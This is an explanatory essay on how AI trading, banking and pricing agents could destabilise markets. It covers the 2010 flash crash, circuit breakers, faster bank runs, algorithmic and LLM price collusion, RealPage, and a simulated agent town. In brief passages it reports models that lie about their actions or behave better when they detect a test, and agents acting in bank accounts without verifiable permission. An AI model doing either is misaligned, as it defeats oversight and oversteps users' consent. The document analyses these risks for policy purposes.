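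He is fairly optimistic that AI systems will differ. He asked three chatbots to make "Mary had a little lamb" more elegant and got three quite different verses. This is weak evidence about trading, because systems that write different poems may still all sell when prices drop. He and Brunnermeier both cite better evidence from Anand and colleagues, who found that an AI system's design affects how readily it coordinates with others. Simple algorithms that learn by trial and error coordinated more than language models did.

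The two economists largely agree on diversity. Brunnermeier suggests that regulators could require a mix of trading systems, and he wants customers to be able to switch easily between AI companies. Rajan warns that measures against concentrated ownership can make the agents' decisions more alike. For example, ten companies might sell trading agents built on the same free model, and a regulator that counted companies would see healthy competition. It would have to test how the agents respond to the same fall in prices to learn whether they would all sell together.

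## The flash crash of 2010 and markets faster than their supervisors

The crash of 1987, Rajan's example of many investors selling by the same formula, took a full trading day. By 2010 computers placed most orders in American markets, and a severe fall could take minutes. On the afternoon of 6 May, share prices, already down about 4%, fell another 5–6% and then rebounded almost as quickly. The episode lasted about half an hour, too short for any official to intervene. In the futures market, the fall ended when an exchange's software halted trading for five seconds.

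### A sale that sped up as prices fell

Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September. Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled traders all day on May 6. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index.

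A program did the selling, at a rate set to 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. Tying sales to volume normally makes sense, because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers.

On 6 May, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell all day and hold very little at any moment, bought some of the first contracts the program sold and soon wanted to sell them. Few other buyers were left, so they sold largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The program counted all this trading as volume and sold faster. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, the economist Albert "Pete" Kyle argues that the faster selling probably made the temporary fall in price worse.

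The company had sold the same number of contracts once in the previous year, partly by hand. That sale took more than five hours, an average of at most 250 contracts a minute. On 6 May the program sold about 35,000 in its first 13 minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute. Nobody had designed this amplifying feedback loop as a whole, though each part of it followed a reasonable rule.

By 2:45 p.m. buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, so one sale can trigger the next. The exchange's software checked for such cascades and stopped all trades for five seconds if the waiting stop-loss orders would have moved the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about 0.6%. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarted with an auction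 like the one that opens each day.

The pause came at 2:45:28. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The program kept selling until about 2:51, so the end of its selling can't have started the recovery. The pause most likely did, although a single episode can't rule out that such low prices would have attracted buyers anyway.

Individual shares had no such pause and kept falling. Many trading firms' systems had shut down automatically so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Some of the remaining offers were placeholders at a penny or $100,000, which firms had posted only because they were required to quote a price. Customers' orders went through at those prices. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

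The exchanges cancelled these trades afterwards. They could do so because American share trades then took three days to settle, so neither the money nor the shares had moved. The cut-off was crude, since an investor who had sold 59% below the earlier price got nothing back. Still, an authority that can undo a transaction does not have to be quick. It would lose this advantage if AI agents paid one another in stablecoins, which settle almost at once.

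The regulators took almost five months to explain half an hour of trading, and their explanation was incomplete. Their report did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. In 2015 American prosecutors charged him with placing large sell orders that he never meant to carry out, including on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build a single record of every order for American shares, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020.

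### What the fastest traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this with CFTC records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identify the accounts on both sides. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but never held a large position, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the other 190 or so as market makers. They based these labels only on the three days before the crash, so that an account's behaviour during the crash could not affect its label.

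The 16 accounts were responsible for about a third of trading on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. While the price was falling, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought. The usual middlemen could absorb only a small part of this excess. Most of the rest went to traders who were probably selling shares at the same time to balance their purchases, which would have carried the fall from futures into the stock market.

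Kirilenko and colleagues then measured how each group's holdings moved with the price from second to second, and whether this changed during the crash. It changed for the market makers, but not significantly for the high-frequency traders while prices fell, so these firms neither panicked nor withdrew. The high-frequency traders did sell about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price dropped sharply, but selling into a falling price was normal for them. On the earlier days, they had bought just before rises and sold just before falls. They had made 34% of all purchases that took up sellers' waiting offers, but 58% of those made just before the price went up.

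The study does not establish how much of the fall these firms caused, because prices and holdings affect each other. Other researchers give more weight to the market's structure. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, for example, argue that the usual trading link between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 fund may have broken down. But because the firms' behaviour stayed the same, a regulator watching these 16 accounts for anything unusual would have found very little. The trading habit that contributed to Thursday's crash, when one seller was unusually large, had done no obvious harm on Wednesday. Tests of an AI agent in calm markets could miss a danger for the same reason.

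### Why late corrections overshoot

A supervisor who had seen the fall within a minute might still have struggled to correct it, because a strong response to old information can make a swing larger. Suppose *x*(*t*) is the gap at time *t* between where a market is and where it should be. In each period the authority removes a fraction *k* of the gap it sees, but its reading is *d* periods old:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* × *x*(*t* − *d*).

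If the reading is current (*d* = 0) and *k* is 1, a gap of 100 disappears in one period. If the reading is one period old, the same response produces gaps of 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0, 100 and so on forever, because the authority keeps correcting a gap it has already closed. If the reading is two periods old, the swings grow, and the gap reaches 300 after nine periods.

Simon Levin and Robert May, who studied animal populations that respond to past crowding, published the general condition in 1976. The gap closes only if

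0 < *k* < 2 sin(π / (2(2*d* + 1))).

The second column below gives this limit. The other two columns, derived from the same equation, show what happens if the authority also wants to avoid overshooting.

| Age of the reading, in periods | Gap closes only if *k* is below | No overshoot if *k* is at most | Periods until at least half the gap has closed, at that *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
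| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 | 25 |

Old data therefore delay the correction in two ways, because the authority sees the problem late and must then respond gently. The important quantity is the delay relative to the speed of the market. The Fed can tolerate a lag of almost two years before prices respond because many wages and prices also change slowly. If a market changes every second and the supervisor's data are a minute old, *d* is 60 and *k* must stay below 0.026.

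The model's authority reacts only to the latest reading and takes no account of its earlier corrections. A sensible official would remember that her last correction had yet to show up in the data, and with a good forecast she could safely respond more strongly than the table allows. The model also leaves out random shocks and traders who anticipate the correction and act first.

It is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the gap stays the same size if the authority does nothing. During the flash crash, the gap caused its own further growth. The mathematician S. A. Kuruklis published the condition for this case in 1994. If an untouched gap grows by a fraction 1/*d* or more each period, no constant value of *k* can close it. With a reading ten periods old, that threshold is 10% growth per period.

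Supervisors can get better data, but they will not match the speed of software that trades in thousandths of a second. A circuit breaker slows the market down instead. Nothing trades during a 15-minute halt, so the last price before the halt is still the latest one when it ends.

### The record of trading halts

The United States introduced trading halts for the whole stock market after the 1987 crash, but the fall on 6 May 2010 was too small to trigger them. Regulators then added limits for individual shares. Since 2013, a large company's shares have generally had to trade within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

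These limits failed to keep prices sensible on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a slump in China. The SEC later counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds that day. Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves, had the worst trouble. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper. That day they stayed away because they couldn't value the basket while many of its shares had not opened or were halted. Some funds fell by a third or more while the shares inside them fell much less. Each halt protected one share but took away information that traders in other markets needed. The exchanges later changed how they restart trading after a halt.

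China's experience in January 2016 was worse. A new rule stopped the whole market for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 5%, and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7%. On 4 January, the first day the rule applied, the index hit both limits. On 7 January it hit the first limit within 15 minutes of the market opening, and the second about two minutes after trading resumed. The securities regulator abandoned the rule that evening, after four trading days, and blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who fear a halt rush to sell before it and so cause it.

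*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, explains how this can happen even if everyone is rational. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares cannot reduce their risk during a halt, so they sell as the price nears the limit. Their selling makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely. The Chinese case is only moderate evidence for this, because investors were also selling that week for other reasons, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. But the gap between 5% and 7% was so narrow that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly.

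The American limits are further apart. Trading stops for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 falls 7%, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The first limit triggered a halt on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but the index did not reach the second limit on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found no significant magnet effect. The exchanges were judging their own rule, but the contrast with China supports their finding.

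The halts of 2020 didn't end the fall, however. Share prices reached their lowest point on 23 March, the day the Fed promised to buy as many government bonds as necessary. A five-second pause could be enough to stop the fall in 2010 because nothing had happened to the companies whose shares were falling. In 2020 investors had a real reason to sell, and the halts only gave people time to think and officials time to take other measures.

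AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect, since an agent can continuously estimate the chance of a halt and sell while a person is still assessing the risk. Widely spaced limits would reduce the incentive to sell before a halt. An authority would also have to halt an asset everywhere agents can trade it. If they can sell a digital token that represents a share while trading in the share is halted, the selling will move to the token.

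### The Bank of England's tests for herding

The Bank of England has gone further than most authorities in asking whether AI agents need similar protections. In *Agents of change*, a speech in June, its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden (2026), said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent "is unlikely to be realistic". The E-mini data support her view, since about 15 high-frequency accounts together made six trades a second in the days before the flash crash. If a person needs ten seconds to approve a trade, it would take 60 people working without a break to approve those accounts' trades in this one futures contract.

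A person can still be answerable. *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026), from the Hong Kong news service 信報財經新聞, reports that Breeden also insisted on having a human responsible for each model. She compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when watched. This responsibility gives a firm a reason to test its agents and limit what they can do, but it works mostly before and after a crash. During a crash, the firm depends on the limits it has already built in.

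Breeden worries that trading agents may respond to the same trigger in the same way and amplify a fall. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on simulated markets to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. The simulations can also test remedies. One is to include public goals, such as stable markets, in the agents' objectives. Another is a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

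Such experiments can vary one feature of an agent at a time, which nobody could do with the traders of 1987. They share a weakness with Breeden's comparison, because an agent that recognises a simulation may behave better in it than in a real market. A kill switch also requires a person or a rule to decide within seconds that the models are at fault. Brunnermeier doubts that kill switches would work, and if agents could anticipate one, it might have its own magnet effect.

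There is still time to find out. Breeden noted that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. In April, Breeden had told Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that more advanced forms of AI did not yet pose a risk to the financial system as a whole, but that the risks could grow rapidly. The committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened and called for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden rejected the accusation and pointed to the simulations and wider work on scenarios.

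By October the Bank was considering such a test, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents might collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The committee's own assessment that month also covered payments and investment services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

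The Bank has less legal power over the companies that build the models than over banks. The British Treasury can designate a technology supplier as a "critical third party", which puts the supplier's services to financial firms under the Bank's oversight. Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the Treasury to do this for the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. The Treasury had not designated any when Breeden replied in April.

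### Bank runs in minutes

Agents could also change how people move bank deposits. A bank lends out most of the money its customers can withdraw at any time, so even a sound bank can fail if too many withdraw it at once. In September 2008 customers of Washington Mutual, then a large American savings bank, withdrew almost $17 billion in ten days. On 9 March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. The bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next morning, but regulators closed it before that happened.

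Michael Barr, the Fed governor who led the review of that failure, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could make bank runs even faster. An agent might notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move its user's money without asking, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Large banks had already caught agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission. *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, reports his concern that a run could unfold within minutes, too fast for banks to raise cash or for supervisors to step in.

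When moving money takes less effort, a bank run becomes more likely as well as faster. Suppose a customer has $1 million at one bank, the government insures $250,000 of it, and she would lose a tenth of the rest, or $75,000, if the bank failed. If moving the money takes an afternoon that she values at $300, it is worth doing once the chance of failure exceeds 0.4%. If an agent can move it for 30 cents, the threshold falls to 0.0004%, and almost any rumour is reason enough to act. If thousands of customers use the same agent, they will all act on the same rumour.

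The same agent could prevent the problem by spreading her million across four banks beforehand, so that the government insured all of it and she had no reason to rush to withdraw it. Few people bother to do this by hand. Whether agents make bank runs more or less likely may therefore depend on what developers and users tell them to do in normal times, and on how much risk governments are willing to insure.

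Barr asked for explicit proof of consent to particular actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and agents bound by both rules and values. Proof of consent would stop the unauthorised agents that banks have found, but it would do little to stop a run in which every customer had told an agent to leave at the first sign of trouble. Technical limits could slow that run, for example by delaying very large transfers for a few hours, but customers who knew about the delay would have a reason to leave sooner, as Chinese investors did in 2016.

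A halt on withdrawals can work if officials use the time well. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed every American bank for about a week while the government decided which were sound, and customers brought much of their cash back when the banks reopened. When Silicon Valley Bank closed on a Friday in 2023, the weekend gave officials time to act, and by Sunday evening the government had decided to guarantee all the bank's deposits. USD Coin, the stablecoin with part of its backing at the bank, kept trading that weekend and lost its dollar peg on Saturday. If agents can move most deposits at any hour, officials will no longer have a weekend to decide what to do.

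## Pricing algorithms in fuel and rental markets

Officials notice a market crash or a bank run as it happens, but they can easily miss prices that stay slightly too high for years. Pricing software at German petrol stations seems to have raised prices in this way without anyone instructing it to. In the United States, competing landlords used the same rent-setting software, and courts and regulators took more than three years to change how it worked.

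Economists call it *collusion* when firms keep prices above the competitive level because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. The collusion is *tacit* if the firms never agree to do this and only watch one another's prices.

Software makes tacit collusion easier because it reacts quickly. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day when both charge a high price and $600 when both charge a competitive one. A station that undercuts the other earns $1,600 a day until its rival responds. If the rival takes a week, the undercutter gains $4,200, and a week of low prices afterwards costs it only $2,800. If the rival's software responds within an hour, the undercutter gains $25, and a single day of low prices costs it $400. Undercutting then loses money, so both stations keep their prices high.

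### How two algorithms learn to charge more

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would discover this by themselves. They simulated two firms with similar products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.9.

In each period, each firm's algorithm saw both prices from the period before and chose one of 15 new ones. It kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every price in every situation. With 225 possible pairs of past prices, that made 3,375 estimates. After each period it revised the one it had just used:

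new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit this period + *δ* × best estimate for the new situation).

Here *α* sets how fast the algorithm learns and *δ* sets how much weight it gives the future. At first the algorithm chose prices at random, and later it nearly always chose the price with the highest estimate. The algorithms started with no knowledge of the market, had no instructions to cooperate and could not communicate.

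Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a *profit gain*,

*Δ* = (*π* − *π*<sub>N</sub>)/(*π*<sub>M</sub> − *π*<sub>N</sub>),

where *π* is the average profit per firm, *π*<sub>N</sub> the profit under competition and *π*<sub>M</sub> the profit if the firms acted as a monopoly. The gain was between 70% and 90% for every combination of learning settings they tried. In their main experiment it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

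High prices could mean that the algorithms had learned badly. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, then let both continue as they had learned. When both had been charging 1.78, the other algorithm cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. This price war made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Algorithms that could not remember past prices, and so could not retaliate, stayed close to the competitive price.

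With typical settings, the algorithms took 850,000 periods to learn, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes. A firm could first train its algorithm in a simulation, which takes seconds, but much of what it learned would apply only to the opponent it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

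### German petrol stations

Software that learns from its own pricing became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stations must report their prices to a public database, which helps drivers find cheap fuel but also lets software track every nearby competitor. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to study how the software affected stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it.

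No public record shows which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behavior. Two of them explain the method in a shorter article with the same title (Clark and Ershov, 2023). For each station, the team measured how many times a day it changed prices, how fast it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed suddenly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

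Stations that were about to raise their margins anyway might have been more likely to buy the software, so the team predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology for reasons unrelated to any one local market. The team estimated that the software raised margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Assad's 2020 working-paper version put the rise in two-station markets at 28%, with no change if only one station adopted.

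This is probably because both stations have to be able to retaliate quickly. If only one has the software, its neighbour gains little from cutting prices, but that station can still undercut a neighbour that changes prices by hand. Once both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to follow its price rises. This looks much like the retaliation in the simulations.

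The evidence is still indirect. The team could not see the software, and two stations with the same supplier might have coordinated through that supplier instead of learning separately. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software firm behaved anticompetitively. The cost to each driver was small. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre, a 40% higher margin adds about 3 cents to the price, which few drivers would notice among daily price changes.

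### High prices without collusion

Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed in 2023 that algorithms can raise prices even if nobody retaliates and nobody makes a mistake. They studied online retailers and found that some could change prices much more often than others. Suppose two online pharmacies sell an allergy medicine that costs them nothing, and each sells

12 − 2 × its own price + 1.5 × its rival's price

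packs an hour. If both set their prices at the same moment, each charges $4.80. Now suppose one can change its price only on Mondays, while the other can respond at once. The slow pharmacy expects its rival to follow any price cut, so it gains less from cutting. Its best price is $5.74, and the fast pharmacy then charges $5.15. Both earn more than before, and the fast one gains most.

In Brown and MacKay's model, one firm with faster software is enough to raise everyone's prices. Among the German stations, a single adopter made no difference, so retaliation explains their prices better. The model may suit online shops, where some firms have much better software than others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites evidence for both explanations and notes that Amazon sellers have used repricing software in ways consistent with tacit collusion.

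Economists also dispute whether Calvano and colleagues' algorithms really colluded. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices depended heavily on how the algorithms were designed. Algorithms that learned only from the price they had charged ended up with high prices, while those that also worked out what other prices would have earned ended up much closer to competitive prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that algorithms that explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies.

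Tadigotla (2026), in *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, cites two new objections. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel question whether the learned prices meet an economically meaningful definition of collusion. Kauê Lopes de Moraes and Rodrigo De-Losso argue that forcing a price cut on trained algorithms, as Calvano and colleagues did, cannot clearly show that the threat of a price war keeps prices high.

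*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, lists statistical mistakes as another possible cause of high prices. For example, two shops might happen to raise their prices in the same week. Each loses few customers because the other's price has also risen, so its software underestimates how many it would lose by raising its price alone. Drivers and renters pay the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. A firm has good reason to fix a mistake that reduces its profit, but it makes money from successful collusion.

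Language models weaken the objection that learning takes too long. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in a market like Calvano and colleagues', with plain-language instructions to seek long-run profit. Prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 periods. They were lower, but still above that level, when the instructions reminded the model that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. In their written reasoning, the models said they wanted to avoid price wars. A manager could therefore change how hard an AI agent competes by putting a harmless-looking sentence in its instructions.

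Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found something similar in simulated financial markets. Their algorithms had private information about an asset's value and learned to trade on it less aggressively, which raised their combined profits and made market prices less informative. When there was little random trading, the threat of retaliation kept the algorithms from trading more aggressively. When there was a lot, they gave up aggressive strategies after a few unlucky losses. They all made this mistake because they all learned in the same way.

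### Why the law looks for an agreement

American law bans agreements that restrain trade, and most other countries' competition laws also require some agreement or contact between firms for a violation. Two stations that each install pricing software and let it learn have not made an agreement. Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting such software independently would be legal in most places, even if prices rise.

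Courts had good reasons for this rule when people set prices. High prices can come from high costs or strong demand, and a judge cannot see whether a manager privately plans to punish rivals' price cuts. Courts would also find it hard to order a shopkeeper to ignore the price across the street. So they looked for meetings, phone calls and emails between competitors, but learning algorithms can collude without any of these.

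Competitors may not break antitrust law just by using the same pricing software. Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued several hotels that used the same program, and a federal appeals court rejected their case in August 2025. Each hotel had bought the software independently, and the software did not share one hotel's confidential data with the others.

### The RealPage case

RealPage, a Texas company, is the largest American supplier of software that recommends apartment rents. The case against it was easier to bring because landlords had contracts with RealPage and gave it confidential data, which it used to recommend rents to competing landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), these data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy.

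The Justice Department also objected that the software, which calculated a floor and a ceiling for rents from competitors' data, could recommend rents above the ceiling but not below the floor. Landlords could set the software to accept its recommendations automatically. They also discussed pricing strategies at meetings that RealPage hosted. WSOC-TV reports that North Carolina's attorney general alleged landlords used RealPage for about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the state's largest metropolitan areas.

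The news organisation ProPublica described the software in October 2022, and renters soon began to sue. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, added six landlords in January 2025 and announced a settlement with RealPage that November. RealPage had to follow the terms from then on, and a judge approved them in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The binding restriction thus came 37 months after the first press report.

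Under the settlement, RealPage's software may now use only the landlord's own data and public data to recommend a rent, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from a current lease. It may not use such data to build models of local markets. If the software can recommend rents above the ceiling, it must also be able to go below the floor by the same percentage, which each landlord sets. A monitor checks compliance for at least three years, and the government can inspect the code. The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

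RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing in the federal settlement, according to Newsday. Landlords paid more, and in October 2026 a court approved nearly $360 million in settlements with renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Greystar, one of the largest landlords in the country, also paid $7 million to a group of states. Some governments are still suing RealPage, including the District of Columbia. A judge has cancelled its March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

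Economists disagree about how much the software cost renters. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. In 2024 the White House's economic advisers, who worked for the administration that was suing RealPage, put the increase at $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023. By the advisers' estimate, the renters' settlements cover about five weeks of the added rent.

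There is little evidence yet on whether the settlement lowered rents. RealPage has followed its terms for only about a year, most leases last that long, and the number of newly built apartments also affects rents. One critic quoted in Common Dreams calls it a "sham settlement" because landlords can still use public data to set rents together. A similar restriction would probably have changed little at the German stations, because their software could also rely on competitors' public prices.

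### The California and New York laws

Two states tried to close some of these gaps in October 2025. California's law covers any pricing method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data, public or confidential. Firms may not use such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and nobody may coerce a firm into following its recommendations. The law also makes it easier to start a case under California's competition law, because plaintiffs no longer have to present facts that tend to rule out independent decisions by the firms. Presenting such facts is often impossible before seeing the firms' documents.

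New York's law covers only housing but goes further. It treats a landlord as having made an illegal agreement if the landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents with software that bases its recommendations on several landlords' combined data. Prosecutors therefore don't need to find a meeting or an email to prove an agreement. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that it violated the company's freedom of speech by banning advice based on public information. A separate New York law requires shops to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, which helps customers notice personalised prices but doesn't address collusion.

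Neither state's law would clearly cover two petrol stations whose different software had learned to keep prices high. Germany's competition authority might be able to act in such a case, because since 2023 it has had the power to order changes in a market where competition persistently fails, even if no firm has broken the law. It must first complete a formal inquiry into the industry, so this remedy is also slow.

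### Comparing the remedies

Making firms liable for harm caused by their pricing algorithms gives them a reason to test the software and monitor its prices, and regulators don't have to understand how it works. American law lets victims of illegal price-fixing recover three times their losses. If a firm's gain equals its customers' loss, this deters the firm only if the chance of having to pay in full is greater than one in three, and most cases settle for much less. California has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. But victims still have to show that the firm broke a rule, and tacit collusion doesn't break one. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of harm emerged, firms might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement. It also raised the possibility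 of holding software suppliers liable.

**Limits on data.** A ban on sharing confidential data is fairly easy to check and directly addresses companies like RealPage. A stricter rule could bar algorithms from using competitors' prices at all. Calvano and colleagues' results for algorithms without memory suggest that this might work, but software can often infer a competitor's price cut from a fall in the seller's own sales. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites later work by the same team in which algorithms learned to collude even with imperfect information about their rivals. The stricter rule would also stop shops from automatically matching competitors' lower prices, a practice that often benefits customers.

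Regulators could limit how often firms change prices. If all firms had to set prices at the same time once a day, none would have the speed advantage that Brown and MacKay model, and a firm that undercut its rivals would keep the extra customers for at least a day. But Western Australia already requires petrol stations to fix their prices for 24 hours, and David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that stations in Perth learned to coordinate their prices anyway, without algorithms. In Tadigotla's simulations, neither slower price changes nor older data about competitors consistently made buyers better off. Slower pricing might also make it harder for a central bank to reduce inflation.

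**Audits.** Calvano and colleagues note that a court can order a firm to hand over its algorithm and can then test it in a simulated market, which it could never do with a manager. De Moraes and De-Losso's objection also applies to this test, since an algorithm's response to a forced price cut may not show why its prices are high.

An auditor can also work from past prices. The survey of no-regret algorithms describes a method by Jason Hartline and colleagues based on *regret*, the extra profit a firm could have made with a different price, given what its competitors charged. If both pharmacies in the earlier example charge $12, as a monopolist would, each earns $72 an hour. Either could have earned $112.50 by charging $7.50. A firm that gives up $40.50 every hour for a year either is badly mistaken or expects retaliation. The auditor doesn't need the code, but has to estimate costs and demand.

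This test would barely detect the problem that Brown and MacKay describe. The slow pharmacy that charges $5.74 gives up only about $1.30 an hour, and the fast one gives up nothing. A laboratory test can also miss collusion, because algorithms that collude with a familiar competitor may not do so with a new one. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms lost most of their extra profit when they met a new competitor, so an auditor who tested one this way might wrongly conclude that it was harmless. Auditors would need to test algorithms against the competitors they face in the market, and to repeat the test whenever a supplier updates an algorithm.

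## A simulated town of 100 AI agents

An auditor can test pricing software in a simulated market with a few competitors. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a whole town, in which 100 AI agents work, shop, run businesses and set prices. When many more tourists came, the businesses took in several times as much money, but the agents who worked in them earned no more. This matters for steering an economy because taxes, subsidies and interest rates work only if somebody reacts to a change in prices or income.

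### Where the tourists' money went

The town copies the map of Lakeside, a tourist district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses and 3,981 menu items. Each agent ran on a language model, had a wallet and a bank account, and chose among 19 actions, such as buying food, starting a shift or inviting a neighbour to talk. Some agents owned a business and could set prices and pay wages. Money could enter or leave only through separate accounts for tourists and the government. Regmi and colleagues checked the total amount of money after every simulated hour, and it balanced each time in all 91 runs they used.

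Most runs lasted two simulated weeks. Tourists arrived at an average rate of one every two hours in the quietest runs and six an hour in the busiest.

| Amounts in Nepalese rupees | Fewest tourists | Most tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists' spending | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.9 |
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that sold anything | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue of each of those businesses | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
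| Wages paid | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Share of menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

The small differences in wages and repricing could easily be chance. As a share of revenue, wages fell from 90% to 20%. In a human town, busy cafés would pay for extra shifts, and the waiters would spend their wages in other shops. Neither happened in the simulation. Excluding the tourists' spending, revenue was about 202,000 rupees in the quiet runs and 203,000 in the busy ones, so the residents apparently bought no more when the town was busy.

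In other runs, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees, about a fifth of median wealth, to 20 agents chosen at random. Thirteen days later, those agents still held 96.7% of it. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, or 4% of the grant, and that difference could be due to chance. Regmi and colleagues contrast this with human households, which typically spend 20–50% of a windfall.

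The human figures usually cover several months, so the contrast is less striking than it looks. A household that spends 25% of a payment evenly over three months has spent 3.6% of it after 13 days. People probably spend fastest when the money is new, so the agents may still have been unusually slow to spend, but 13 days is too short to tell by how much.

### Why the owners did so little

The owners rarely tried to change anything. In a typical run the agents took about 28,000 actions, and only about 18 of them set a price. Regmi and colleagues don't conclude that the agents were irrational. The menus already had prices, and nothing happened to an owner who left them alone. A different *prompt*, the written instructions that a model receives, might have been enough to restore the response, for example by reminding owners that they could raise wages when they were busy. Regmi and colleagues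 say this result would refute their main claim, but they did not test it.

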